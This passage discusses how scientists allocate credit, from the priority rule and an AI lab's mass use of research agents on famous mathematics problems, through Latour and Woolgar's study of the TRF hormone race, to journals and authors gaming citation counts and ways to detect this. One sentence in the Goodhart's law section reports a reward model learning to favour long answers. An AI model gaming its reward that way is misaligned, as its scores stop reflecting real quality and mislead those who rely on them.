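### Does the priority rule still divide effort well?

Strevens defended the priority rule as a way to distribute researchers among projects before anyone knows which will succeed. OpenAI started work after hearing that somebody had already succeeded. If it had cared only about priority and believed the rumour, it should not have started, since coming second would earn no credit. Willison thinks it saw a chance to demonstrate its latest model, which would be worth doing even if it came second.

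The rumour was also wrong about Navier–Stokes, and this made it useful. Credit alone doesn't draw people to work that looks hopeless, but when they hear that someone has solved a problem, they stop thinking it hopeless. Willison compares this to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it and find it. The September race produced more than duplicates. The pair proved blowup for Euler with a force, and OpenAI proved it for Euler without a force and for Navier–Stokes with one.

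The priority rule played no part in how OpenAI divided the work among its agents. The company assigned agents to rival versions of the problem, told them to try different approaches, pooled their findings and moved them when one problem looked promising. OpenAI was to its 10,000 agents the superintendent that Strevens had only imagined. This arrangement removes the crowding that Kitcher worried about, because an agent doesn't need a prize to work on the less promising approach.

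Using AI makes the choice of goals more important. Human researchers can't easily retrain for a new field, which limits how many can work on the same famous problem. OpenAI moved its agents between fields within days. It also took its targets largely from the Clay Institute's list, so it was using peer credit as a proxy for significance when it decided where to spend its money. Peer credit was probably a reasonable guide for Navier–Stokes, but OpenAI would have assigned the same agents to a worthless problem that was equally famous.

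Competition from a laboratory like this could also drive ordinary researchers out of a field. In the example from Bergstrom and colleagues, Alice and Bob have 10 and 5 units of scientific capital, and both can expect to gain from racing each other. If a company entered with 100 units, Alice's expected payoff would fall to −2.7 and Bob's to −3.3, so both would leave. Alice would expect a loss even with Bob gone. The company would still solve the problem, perhaps sooner, but any approach that only Alice would have tried would be lost unless the company's agents happened to try it.

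Researchers can instead keep competing without disclosing their work. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned after OpenAI's announcement that researchers may stop sharing promising directions, because a rumour can now set off a huge AI effort before the original project is finished. Dasgupta and David defended the priority rule because it makes scientists publish quickly. In September it led the two researchers to release their papers weeks early, which somewhat reduced the papers' quality. But if everyone keeps their work secret until publication, publishing sooner does not make up for it.

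A mathematician could protect a claim by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a Lean file. This short code reveals nothing about the proof, but the mathematician could later use it to show that the file existed when the code was published. This would do for proofs roughly what the Protein Data Bank does for structures. However, posting the fingerprint with the name of the problem would also confirm the rumour.

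AI search has one clear advantage for the division of labour, because it can finish programmes that people have neglected. In October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. The proof built on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban had developed in the 1980s. In the roughly forty years since, the credit offered under the priority rule had not attracted enough people to finish the work. The physicist Edward Witten said that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s.

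Someone still has to do the groundwork, as Balaban did, but the priority rule gives credit for the last step. Martínez-Zoroa and Córdoba spent years on an approach that made them oddities in their field, and then two teams using AI models took the final steps. Martínez-Zoroa said it would have been nice to finish the work themselves. Mathematicians gave them credit outside the rule. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, called the two men the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

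## The hormone laboratory in which credit was studied as credibility

Priority disputes show how scientists argue about credit after a discovery. The French philosopher Bruno Latour studied what they do with it day to day by observing Roger Guillemin's laboratory at the Salk Institute in California from October 1975 to August 1977. The laboratory studied hormones through which the brain controls the body's glands. In *Laboratory Life*, Latour and the English sociologist Steve Woolgar (1979) argued that recognition for past work is only a small part of what credit means to scientists. They argued that it also means credibility, the standing that lets scientists go on doing research.

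### How finding TRF became harder

The laboratory's best-known result was the structure of thyrotropin releasing factor (TRF), a substance from the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. TRF makes the pituitary gland release a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. By 1962 hormone specialists agreed that the brain controlled this process, but nobody knew the structure of the substance responsible.

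A Japanese researcher, Schibuzawa, claimed to have isolated TRF and published a list of its amino acids. Other laboratories found that his samples had no effect. Such claims were so common in the field that one pharmacologist joked that he believed only the retractions. In 1963 Guillemin published a review with fourteen conditions a substance should meet before anyone accepted it as a new releasing factor. Researchers had to rule out known hormones and faults in their tests, which required a team of specialists and a lot of equipment.

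Most of his rivals couldn't afford this. A chemist working for Geoffrey Harris, one of the founders of the field, gave up because no English laboratory could match American funding. Schreiber, in Prague, needed 20,000 hypothalami instead of the 200 he had expected, and according to a colleague he also waited half a year for radioactive iodine. Schibuzawa left research. Latour and Woolgar say that later work proved his claims except for the list of amino acids, but that is a large exception because nobody could have guessed the amino acids.

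Guillemin therefore gained from the stricter standard, which suited the laboratory that American agencies were paying him to build. The standard also got rid of much bad evidence.

Guillemin's one remaining serious rival was Andrew Schally, who had once worked for him. Schally extracted TRF from pigs' brains, while Guillemin used sheep's. In 1966 Guillemin's group reported that enzymes that break up peptides (short chains of amino acids) didn't destroy TRF, and suggested that it wasn't a simple peptide. Schally had found three amino acids in equal amounts in his sample, but they made up only 30 per cent of its weight. He ordered synthetic versions of the three acids' possible arrangements. None worked, and he concluded that the other 70 per cent must be essential, later explaining that "we believed Guillemin."

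Latour and Woolgar think Schally would have found the structure in 1966 if he had trusted his own results. They are probably too generous, because the three amino acids do nothing until a chemist modifies both ends of the chain, and neither group reported this until 1969. But he set aside good evidence partly because a more credible scientist disagreed with it.

By the end of 1968 the US National Institutes of Health had spent so much for so little result that it was threatening to stop funding the research. It called the researchers to a meeting in Tucson in January 1969, where Guillemin's chemist, Roger Burgus, reported that the same three amino acids made up about 80 per cent of a purer sample. Schally realised he had been right and went back to work.

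That autumn Schally's group declared natural and synthetic TRF identical, after comparing how far each travelled along a coated plate. Burgus didn't consider this proof. He spent months working out how to get TRF into a mass spectrometer, which identifies a molecule by the masses of its fragments, and Schally's group beat him by about two months. Caution had helped Guillemin against his weaker rivals, but here it kept him from clearly beating Schally, his strongest rival.

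Other researchers cited Guillemin's and Schally's groups about equally, and the two men shared in the 1977 Nobel Prize in medicine. Hill and Stein found a similar division of citations in races over protein structures. Neither group was satisfied with the equal split, and a member of Schally's complained that Guillemin's had got half the credit "even though they had got there last".

### The credibility cycle

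Latour and Woolgar describe research as a cycle in which scientists convert credibility from one form into another. Recognition helps a scientist win a grant, which she spends on equipment. The equipment produces data, which support the arguments she publishes in articles. If colleagues read the articles and believe them, she gains recognition and can apply for a larger grant.

The career of a scientist the book calls Dietrich shows how this works. He left medicine for research and trained in Munich, which had more prestige than Bern. He chose neurophysiology partly because it wasn't crowded. A senior scientist offered to help him get a permanent post if he located a particular enzyme in the brain. The problem was much harder than promised, but he published several papers on it and got the post. Other researchers claimed to have a pure sample after purifying the enzyme 1,000-fold. Dietrich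 purified it 30,000-fold and showed it still wasn't pure.

He needed a pure sample for his next project, so he moved to Houston to work with someone who said he had one but didn't. He then went to California on a fellowship, where a colleague put him to work on peptides, which interested far more people. Germany had few peptide specialists, and laboratories there began to offer him space, technicians and independence.

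After ten years Dietrich had no awards and fewer than eight citations a year, a poor result if he was working for recognition. But he had done well by Latour and Woolgar's standard, because he had good credentials, methods that produced reliable data, and the prospect of his own laboratory.

Latour and Woolgar therefore treat reward as one stage of the cycle, not as its motive. Their informants often talked about credit for past work, but none of the twenty they interviewed gave it as a reason for choosing a laboratory, a problem or a method. People may be reluctant to admit wanting credit, but Latour and Woolgar answer that their account works whatever the motive, since a scientist who wants to cure diabetes needs grants and data as much as one who wants to be famous.

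That makes the account hard to refute, because almost any career move looks like an investment afterwards. But it does imply that recognition won't help a scientist much if colleagues doubt that she can produce more results. For example, the first paper that the chemist whom the book calls Sparrow wrote at the laboratory described how to synthesise a releasing factor with implications for birth control, and it received hundreds of citations. But he owed much of this success to six co-authors and the laboratory's equipment. His next seven papers received 19 citations in total. When he tried to work independently, he had no space and no grant, and the institute dismissed him.

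### Why scientists want each other's results

In *The Scientific Community* (1965), the American sociologist Warren Hagstrom compared scientific publication to gift exchange. A scientist gives her results to her colleagues, who give her recognition, and by convention no one admits that she expected it. Hagstrom thought this custom helps keep scientists loyal to the norms Merton described.

Latour and Woolgar object that the scientists they met were quite open about expecting something in return. They also complain that Hagstrom's theory can't be disproved, since a scientist's denial that she expects recognition only counts as evidence that she has absorbed the norms. But the laboratory they studied may have been unusual, because they describe its concern for credit as almost pathological. Hagstrom's idea has also survived in Egbert's *The Gift and Open Science* (2018), which uses gift exchange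 to explain why communities that share their research freely are stable and growing.

Pierre Bourdieu, a French sociologist, thought scientists were more like investors than givers of gifts. In *La spécificité du champ scientifique et les conditions sociales du progrès*, Bourdieu (1975) described science as a field in which people in unequal positions compete for authority. He rejected the usual picture of a scientific community because it ignores the power some scientists have over others. Scientists in the field accumulate symbolic capital, which is recognised standing that they can convert into posts, money and students, and then use these to gain more standing.

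They also compete over what counts as good science. Leading scientists influence which problems seem important and which methods seem sound, and they tend to favour what they do well themselves. A newcomer can follow what Bourdieu called a strategy of succession, making modest advances on approved problems until she inherits a senior position. Or she can try subversion, changing the definition of good science, which is much riskier because her work may earn her nothing unless other scientists accept the new definition.

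Guillemin's fourteen conditions look like successful subversion. He and Schally were both immigrants, "obscure little doctors" in Schally's words, and leading physiologists found the chemistry they proposed extremely dull. Once the goal was a chemical structure, the physiologists' skills became secondary. But the plan was closer to succession in that chemists had already won prestige by working out the structures of other hormones, and nothing in it contradicted what endocrinologists believed.

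In his later book *Science of Science and Reflexivity*, Bourdieu observed that the customers for a scientist's work tend to be her most competent and critical competitors. He argues in *The Peculiar History of Scientific Reason* that under certain conditions this mutual criticism turns moves in a struggle for power into something better. He didn't conclude that scientific authority is arbitrary. Latour and Woolgar thought he had failed to explain the main thing, which is why scientists want one another's results.

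Their own answer is that scientists need these results to produce new ones. Diabetes researchers, for example, had trouble measuring the effects of insulin because another hormone, glucagon, also changes blood sugar. When Guillemin's laboratory isolated somatostatin, which suppresses glucagon, the diabetes researchers could remove this interference. A doctor who heard about somatostatin would have been far more eager to try it than to thank its discoverers.

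The American philosopher David Hull developed a similar idea in *Science as a Process* (1988), after following feuding schools of biological classification. In his account, scientists want credit, and the most valuable credit comes when others use their work. But anyone who builds on a false result wastes her time and damages her reputation, so she has a selfish reason to check it. Hull used this to explain why scientists punish fabricating data more severely than stealing ideas, since fabrication hurts everyone who relies on the data and not just one person.

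Latour saw this kind of checking in the laboratory when a senior scientist injected a rat with a peptide that a friend had described as exceptionally powerful. The scientist remarked that the experiment would show how much confidence he had in his friend. Nothing happened to the rat, and both the friend and his claim about the peptide lost credibility.

Hull's mechanism protects only results that somebody depends on. According to a note in *Laboratory Life*, other researchers carefully checked every paper on somatostatin because the hormone mattered for treating diabetes, but at first they accepted almost any claim about endorphin, a newly fashionable substance that acts like an opiate. Credit for a result that others use is therefore better evidence than credit for a result they find interesting, but people often give credit for interest first.

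### Did credit make TRF important?

These accounts suggest that scientists partly create significance by how they allocate credit. Credit brings money and researchers to a subject, and their work gives other people more uses for the subject's results, which then matter more. Fewer than 25 people wrote the 64 papers on isolating TRF that appeared between 1962 and 1970. By 1975 there were 698 papers with the hormone's name in the title.

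Latour and Woolgar make the bolder claim that scientists construct a fact by settling a dispute, and that reality is a consequence of the settlement and so can't explain it. They point out that in 1968 nobody could end the argument over TRF by looking up its real structure.

A realist can reply that the community didn't decide the structure of TRF. From 1966 to 1968, both leading groups believed that TRF wasn't a simple peptide. Guillemin had the most credibility in the field, and his strongest rival had come to agree with him. If agreement among credible people could make something a fact, that belief should have become one. But purer samples contained the same three amino acids, and synthetic versions were inactive in tests until chemists found the right modifications.

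Latour and Woolgar would say that "the right modifications" is a judgement made in hindsight, and that the tests rested on earlier agreements. Both points are true, but they don't explain why the tests kept giving results that neither group wanted. The structure could have affected the scientists' animals in 1968 even though the scientists didn't yet know what it was. Torres (2013) also objects that Latour refuses to explain laboratory results by appealing to nature, but appeals to nature to support his own findings. Latour and Woolgar explicitly say they aren't denying that facts or reality exist, and Latour later insisted in *Do You Believe in Reality* that studies like his had added reality to science.

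A better defense of the strong claim is that the community decided how important the structure was. Harris and others could have gone on studying the physiology with impure extracts, and many of them wanted to. In 1966 the Endocrine Society gave an award to Samuel McCann, a leading physiologist who doubted that TRF existed, while Guillemin and Schally were stuck. Their project looked important partly because they had persuaded funders that a structure was worth having at almost any price.

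However, the importance of a result can depend on people without depending on credit. Somatostatin mattered more because many people have diabetes, and Sparrow's releasing factor because many people want to control their fertility. Those needs would have existed regardless of who received the citations. TRF became useful to hundreds of researchers because, once they knew its structure, they could order it from a chemical company and use the same pure substance in every experiment. They couldn't have done this with the wrong structure, even if it had won a prize.

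Credit also failed to keep a subject important when the results were poor. One scientist told Latour about a field that had boomed after a single exciting experiment. Expectations were so high that people published speculation without doing any experiments. Researchers began to leave after others failed to replicate the original finding.

Credit clearly affected whether anyone got far enough to find out. If the National Institutes of Health had withdrawn its money before Tucson, TRF might have remained known only as an effect of impure brain extract for years. The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the claim. Credit helps determine which possible discoveries are made and how quickly people find uses for them, but it can't make a useless result useful.

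### What a score based on credit would measure

For a realist, a score based on credit can be wrong, and it can be improved by looking for credit that would harm the scientists who gave it if they were mistaken. Hull's account suggests counting the laboratories whose own experiments could fail if a result were wrong, and ignoring those that merely mentioned it. Citations are a poor record of this reliance. As TRF became a standard tool, more researchers worked with the hormone, but they cited the papers that established its structure less and less often.

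In Hagstrom's view, a citation resembles a thank-you note, so citation counts would measure gratitude and good manners as well as use.

If Latour and Woolgar are right, the credit that matters most to scientists is a forecast of who will produce usable data, and citations are a poor measure of that too. Sparrow would have ranked far above Dietrich by citations. Citation rates also differed little between the people who ran Guillemin's laboratory and those who carried out their plans. Between 1970 and 1975, the four leading scientists averaged 8.3 citations for each paper on which they were first author, and eight more junior ones averaged 7.

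Bourdieu's account implies that the score also depends on who had the authority to define good science when the data were collected. In 1966 the score would probably have favoured McCann's approach to TRF, and by 1970 it would have favoured Guillemin's and Schally's. A model trained on journal rank would learn whichever definition the editors used at the time.

The scientists in Guillemin's laboratory plainly didn't think that credit alone creates significance. If it did, credit could never be a wrong measure of significance, because there would be nothing else for it to match. But on Latour's first day there, one of the scientists told him that 99.9 per cent of the literature was meaningless.

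Even on the modest version of the claim, if a funder uses the score to choose subjects, the score will help produce the significance it appears to predict, as reputations do in Merton's account of the Matthew effect. A funder could estimate the size of this effect by choosing at random among proposals with similar scores and later comparing what other people were able to do in the funded and unfunded subjects.

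## Journals and authors who manufacture citations

A funder who relies on a credit-based score changes which subjects get money, and the score can also change how people cite. The clearest evidence comes from the journal impact factor, which is the number of citations that a journal's items from the previous two years receive in one year, divided by the number of citable items it published in those two years. The data company Clarivate calculates it each year for more than 22,000 journals. Its *Journal Citation Reports 2026* (2026) warns against judging individual papers or researchers by such figures. Many universities do it anyway, so authors want to publish in journals with high impact factors and editors want to raise their own journals' impact factors.

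Suppose a journal published 100 citable items in the last two years, and this year they receive 150 citations. Its impact factor is 1.5. If the editor gets 30 authors to each add two references to those items before he accepts their papers, the citations rise to 210 and the impact factor to 2.1, a 40 per cent increase with no change in the science.

### Editors who ask for citations

In 2012 Allen Wilhite and Eric Fong, of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, published the first large survey of this practice, which they called coercive citation. Editors often have good reasons to ask for more references, so Wilhite and Fong defined it narrowly. According to HAI Controversies' *Coercive Self-Citation* (2012), a request counted only if the editor didn't say the manuscript lacked anything, didn't suggest particular works or authors, and asked only for references to the editor's own journal.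 Rice (2012), in *How journals manipulate the importance of research*, quotes an editor of *Leukemia* who told an author that only one of the paper's 42 references was to *Leukemia* and asked for more.

The survey drew 6,672 responses from American academics in economics, sociology, psychology and business. About 40 per cent knew of coercive citation and half of those had experienced it, according to The Conversation's *Unethical journals tell academics to pad their papers with citations*. Editors mostly targeted junior academics. They also preferred papers with few authors, according to Cogsci.nl, to limit how many people would find out. Respondents named 175 of the 832 journals in the study, one of them 49 times, and the five worst offenders were all business journals.

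People whom an editor had pressured may have been keener to reply, so the true share could be well below a fifth. More worryingly, editors of journals known for coercion can get superfluous citations without asking. *Coercive citations in academic journals* (Masip, 2012) reports that 86 per cent of respondents considered coercion inappropriate, but 57 per cent would add such citations before submitting to a journal known for it.

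Some journals have written rules that require authors to cite the journal's own papers. *Controversial editorial practices boost plastic surgeon’s publishing empire* (2026), an investigation by the news site Retraction Watch, found that such requirements had inflated the impact factor of the *International Journal of Surgery*. Authors had to cite reporting guidelines that the journal's founder, Riaz Agha, had developed and published there. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in April that the publisher, Wolters Kluwer, had dropped some of the requirements.

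Requiring authors to cite a particular paper can be legitimate. Two crystallography journals told users of a program called SHELXL to cite the paper that describes it. Kojaku, Livan and Masuda (2020), in *Detecting anomalous citation groups in journal networks*, counted 594 citations to that paper from the two journals in a single year. Without such citations, the impact factor of the journal that published it would have been 22 per cent lower. But the researchers who cited the paper had used the program. Authors who follow a reporting guideline have arguably used it too, though an editor whose journal gains from the citation is badly placed to decide whether they need to cite the guideline.

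### Citation cartels

Clarivate can easily spot a journal that cites itself too much. It has more trouble with citation stacking, in which the extra citations come from another journal. This is informally called a "citation cartel" (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2018).

In 2013 Thomson Reuters, which then owned the Journal Citation Reports, suspended the impact factors of four Brazilian medical journals. Their editors had published articles containing hundreds of references to one another's journals. One editor told *Nature* that Brazil rated its graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals in which students published, so students avoided Brazilian journals and the journals couldn't improve.

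To find a citation cartel, an investigator has to know how often two journals would cite each other without collusion. Journals in the same field exchange many citations, and large journals cite more than small ones. CIDRE, an algorithm developed by Kojaku and colleagues, estimates the expected number of citations from the journals' fields and sizes, and keeps only the links with significantly more citations than expected.

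Suppose we expect a large journal, A, to give a small journal, B, about 20 citations to recent papers, but it gives 90. If B receives 300 such citations altogether, its recipient score is 30 per cent, the share that comes through this suspicious link. If A gives 2,000, its donor score is 4.5 per cent. CIDRE repeatedly removes every journal whose scores are both below 15 per cent, and reports any remaining groups that exchange more than 50 citations.

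Kojaku and colleagues ran CIDRE on citations from 2010 to 2019. It found 12 of the 22 groups that the Journal Citation Reports suspended for stacking, ten of them before the Reports did. It also found 159 groups that the Reports had not suspended. In 58 per cent of these, a single paper or author supplied more than a fifth of the citations within the group, which can happen without a deal between editors.

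In the example, though, CIDRE detects nothing. It removes A because 4.5 per cent is too low, which also removes the suspicious citations and reduces B's score to zero. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?*, found the same problem in real journals. The *Ukrainian Journal of Physical Optics* had a recipient score of 83 per cent, but its donor, *Optik*, had a donor score of only 5.7 per cent, so the algorithm dropped both. CIDRE detected none of 15 pairs that Clarivate had named, although missing data explains some of the failures.

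Looking only at the recipient's side works better. Mohasel Arjomandi's version flagged 10 of 28 journals that Clarivate had listed for stacking, compared with 3.4 per cent of all journals. But that 3.4 per cent is about a thousand of nearly 30,000 journals, and nearly all of them were not on Clarivate's list. Some may be manipulators that Clarivate missed, while others may have innocent explanations, such as a society journal that often cites its companion. A flag is therefore only a reason for an expert to examine the journal.

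Authors can form cartels too, and mathematics is especially vulnerable because mathematicians publish few papers and cite sparingly. In 2019, a university in Taiwan that offered no degree in mathematics had the most mathematicians on Clarivate's list of Highly Cited Researchers. Ilka Agricola and colleagues pointed this out in a 2025 report for the International Mathematical Union and the International Council for Industrial and Applied Mathematics.

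Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list in 2023. David Pendlebury, its head of research analysis, explained in Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers* that one topic had come to dominate the field, with "all the markings of people gaming". Clarivate restored the category in November 2025, after devising a method that he believed would let the truly influential mathematicians resurface.

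### Citations for sale

Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Google Scholar is manipulatable* that an author can get citations without help from colleagues. They invented a scientist at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news under the scientist's name, citing only one another. They uploaded the papers to three preprint servers, which post papers without peer review. Google Scholar, Google's free search engine for research, credited the scientist with 380 citations, the total if each paper cites the other 19. This made the scientist the 36th most cited researcher on fake news.

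One server later deleted the papers, but Google Scholar kept counting the citations in them. *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013) had already shown that false papers could raise Google Scholar's citation counts, so Google had had about ten years to fix the problem.

Ibrahim and colleagues also bought 50 citations for their invented scientist from a company that advertised a citation "booster". The citations came in five papers, four of which appeared one after another in a special issue of a journal that mainly covers chemistry. Two of the five papers mentioned none of their listed references in the main text. The reference lists also contained batches of references to other researchers, so the company was probably filling several orders at once. Ibrahim and colleagues call this sort of company a citation mill, a term that echoes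 "paper mill", a business that writes and sells papers.

People presumably buy citations because employers count them. Ibrahim and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities, and most who replied said they considered citations when hiring or promoting. Over 60 per cent of this group relied mainly on Google Scholar. Only 574 replied, less than 2 per cent, so the survey can't show how common the practice is.

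A single purchased citation looks like any other, because the buyer and seller need have no other connection. Buyers can be detected because their citations arrive in bulk. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose the c²-index, the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. One scientist scored 45 because 45 papers had each cited 45 of that person's works, for a total of 2,025 citations, all in the same year.

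Famous scientists can also have a high c²-index, so Ibrahim and colleagues multiply it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from the papers that count toward it. No Nobel laureate scored above 2 on the adjusted index, while 485 scientists scored at least 5. But a seller who knows about the c²-index can lower it to 1 by spreading 2,025 citations over 2,025 papers, which language models have made much cheaper to write.

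### What the countermeasures catch

Clarivate usually penalises journals by withholding their impact factors. Clarivate's *Journals Suppressed from 2024 JCR Data (2025 release)* (2025) lists 20 journals, 16 for self-citation and four for stacking. *Media Education* supplied 92 per cent of the citations in its own impact factor. *Chemical Methodologies* received 17 per cent of its citations from *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*. The chief executive of *Chemical Methodologies*' publisher contested the decision in correspondence seen by Retraction Watch (2025), arguing that the two journals' subjects overlap. Wiley, which publishes *Applied Organometallic Chemistry*, said it had found no integrity issues. Clarivate doesn't accuse the journals it suppresses of wrongdoing.

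The list catches only large distortions. In the example at the start, suppose 15 of the original 150 citations came from the journal itself. Adding the 60 coerced citations brings self-citations to 75 of 210, or 36 per cent. The lowest share among the journals on the 2025 self-citation list was 49 per cent, so an editor could probably raise a journal's impact factor by 40 per cent and stay off the list. The 20 journals listed are about 0.1 per cent of those with impact factors, whereas respondents named about a fifth of the journals in Wilhite and Fong's survey. One complaint is weaker evidence than Clarivate's data, but the share named in the survey is roughly 200 times the share listed.

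In 2025 Clarivate also stopped counting citations to and from retracted papers. According to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports 2025* (2025), these made up only about 20,000 of the 4.6 million citations in the previous year's calculations. The rule won't do much against cartels, because retractions typically take years, and by then Clarivate has already published the impact factor that the citations raised.

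Journals seem to respond more to the threat of losing their place in Web of Science, Clarivate's index of journals. In September 2024 Clarivate stopped indexing new papers from *Heliyon*, a very large journal covering many fields. Retraction Watch's *Clarivate removes hold on mega-journal Heliyon after internal audit, 650+ retractions* reports that *Heliyon* retracted more than 650 articles before Clarivate lifted the hold. Clarivate also paused coverage of Agha's surgery journals a week after Retraction Watch published its investigation, which suggests that Clarivate depends partly on journalists to find problems.

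The two mathematical bodies want to reduce the demand for citations. They jointly recommend that institutions rely on experts who read the work instead of on citation counts, and that mathematicians not publish in, review for or edit predatory journals. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025), a European call to action based on their report, adds that editors have special duties and classifies editorial pressure to add citations as a form of gaming. But citations count towards university rankings, so a university that stops rewarding them while its rivals continue may fall behind.

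### Four ways a measure can fail

Deliberate gaming is only one of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains them.

A committee can favor lucky papers even if everyone is honest. Suppose a paper's citation score is its significance plus luck, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. On average, a paper that scores 10 points above the mean will then be only 5 points above the mean in significance, because the highest scores tend to go to papers that were also lucky. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest failure to correct, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount the score accordingly.

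A measure may also work over its usual range but fail at the extremes. Mohasel Arjomandi calculated that counting every citing item in an open database would give the taxonomy journal *Zootaxa* an impact factor above 600 for 2020. Nearly all of these citations came from records of biodiversity data downloads, which list the publications behind the data. The records are legitimate, but *Zootaxa* topped the list because of a quirk of the database.

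People can also pursue something that correlates with significance but doesn't cause it. Papers in leading journals are probably better on average, because editors select them. But in Hill and Stein's protein races, the difference in journals accounted for most of the citation gap between two nearly identical structures. A university that pays its staff to get the same papers into better journals will therefore gain citations without improving its research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a similar mistake in AI, where a model trained to score answers learns to favour long ones because good answers are often long.

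Coerced, traded and purchased citations are deliberate gaming. They are harder to correct for than noise because the people responsible can adapt to the correction, as a citation mill could adapt to the c²-index.

Aiming harder at a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that which one happens depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but not negligible. Citation counts may well fit this pattern, since most authors never buy a citation but one received 2,025 suspicious ones in a year. If so, a university may do fairly well by using counts to screen out the bottom half of its applicants, but hiring only the most cited could be worse than ignoring the counts.

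### Do counts still agree with experts?

Most citations are presumably honest, and defenders of citation counts can point to evidence from national research assessments. The UK's Research Excellence Framework relies mainly on peer review to assess universities' research. In 2015 an influential report, *The Metric Tide*, found that citation metrics agreed poorly with the reviewers. *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review* (2018) objects that the report compared individual publications, although the Framework is meant to judge institutions. At the institutional level, metrics agreed quite well with peer review in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

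Reviewers also disagree with one another, so nobody should expect metrics to match them perfectly. In an Italian assessment, metrics agreed with reviewers at least as well as two independent reviewers agreed with each other, though critics dispute this result. *Metrics and peer review agreement at the institutional level* (2020) found that both kinds of agreement tended to be higher for institutions than for single publications.

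Averaging probably explains much of the improvement, because the random error in an average over 100 papers is typically only a tenth of the error in one paper's count. This is a good argument for using counts to compare large departments, but it doesn't help a committee choosing between two job candidates. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are all in the same direction, and errors of this kind put a university with no mathematics degree at the top of a list of mathematicians.

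Agreement with reviewers also isn't enough to pass the prediction test, because reviewers who can see the authors' names and the journal may favour the same famous people that citing authors do.

The British comparison also comes from a system that based funding mainly on reviewers' judgements, so universities had less reason to inflate their citation counts. If the government replaced the reviewers with citation counts because the two agree, universities would have a much stronger reason to inflate the counts, and the agreement might not last.

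## The disruption index as an alternative to counting citations

Even an honest citation count shows only how often people cited a paper. A paper that opens a new subject can receive as many citations as one that adds a useful detail to an old subject. In *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, Funk and Owen-Smith (2017) proposed a way to distinguish the two. They studied patents, which list the earlier inventions they build on, and examined whether later inventors cite a patent instead of its sources or along with them.

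### From citations to a score

Their CD index (C for consolidating, D for destabilising), now usually called the disruption index, runs from −1 to 1. For a scientific paper, the formula is

(i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

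Suppose 10 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 5 cite both the paper and its references, and 5 cite only the references. The paper's disruption score is (10 − 5)/20, or 0.25, which makes it mildly disruptive. If 85 papers cited only the references, the score would fall to 5/100, or 0.05, even though the citations to the paper itself were the same.

The length of the reference list also affects the score. Suppose the original paper had cited one more work, a famous one. Another 80 later papers cite the famous work but not the original, and 4 of the 10 that had cited only the original also cite the famous work. Now i is 6, j is 9 and k is 85, so the score is −0.03, which makes the paper mildly consolidating. If a database loses the paper's reference list, all 15 papers that cite it count towards i, and it scores 1, the maximum.

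Some of the scores that Funk and Owen-Smith calculated for patents are convincing. A method of inserting foreign genes into cells, which earned Columbia University some $790 million, scored 0.95. Of the nearly 340 later patents that cited it, only one also cited its sources, and another 14 patents cited the sources but not the Columbia patent. Monsanto's patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's weedkiller scored −0.85, because all 150 patents that cited it also cited its sources. The patent on the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA, scored 1, the maximum. But it cited no earlier patents, so a single later citation would have given it the same score.

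Across 2.9 million patents, the index had a correlation of only 0.03 with the number of citations. Whatever it measures, it isn't popularity.

### Small teams and shrinking scores

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans popularized the index in 2019, when they applied it to more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Single-author papers were 72 per cent more likely than five-author papers to be in the top 5 per cent for disruption. Wu, Wang and Evans concluded that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it.

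In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents were becoming less disruptive. They studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, counting citations over five years. Between 1945 and 2010 the average score for papers fell by more than 90 per cent, and in the social sciences it fell from 0.52 to 0.04. The average score for patents fell by more than 78 per cent between 1980 and 2010.

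An average of 0.52 is very high for this index (Funk and Owen-Smith's patents averaged 0.07). Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*. A bug in plotting software had dropped the highest values from the 2023 paper's histograms, which hid 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1. In SciSciNet, an open database that the team used in place of the original, 97 per cent of the papers scoring 1 listed no references.

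Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. References are missing more often from older records, so the average score falls as record-keeping improves. When the team removed every paper that scored 1, the decline in scores for papers almost completely disappeared, though patents still showed a smaller decline. They also added one variable to the 2023 study's regression for papers, whether the record listed any references, and the share of variation explained rose from 15 to 95 per cent.

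The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), answered in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. They reran the analysis with the critics' data and regression, and still found a significant decline. *Nature* published the critique and a reply together on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted their paper. By then the critics had softened their title to say that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline.

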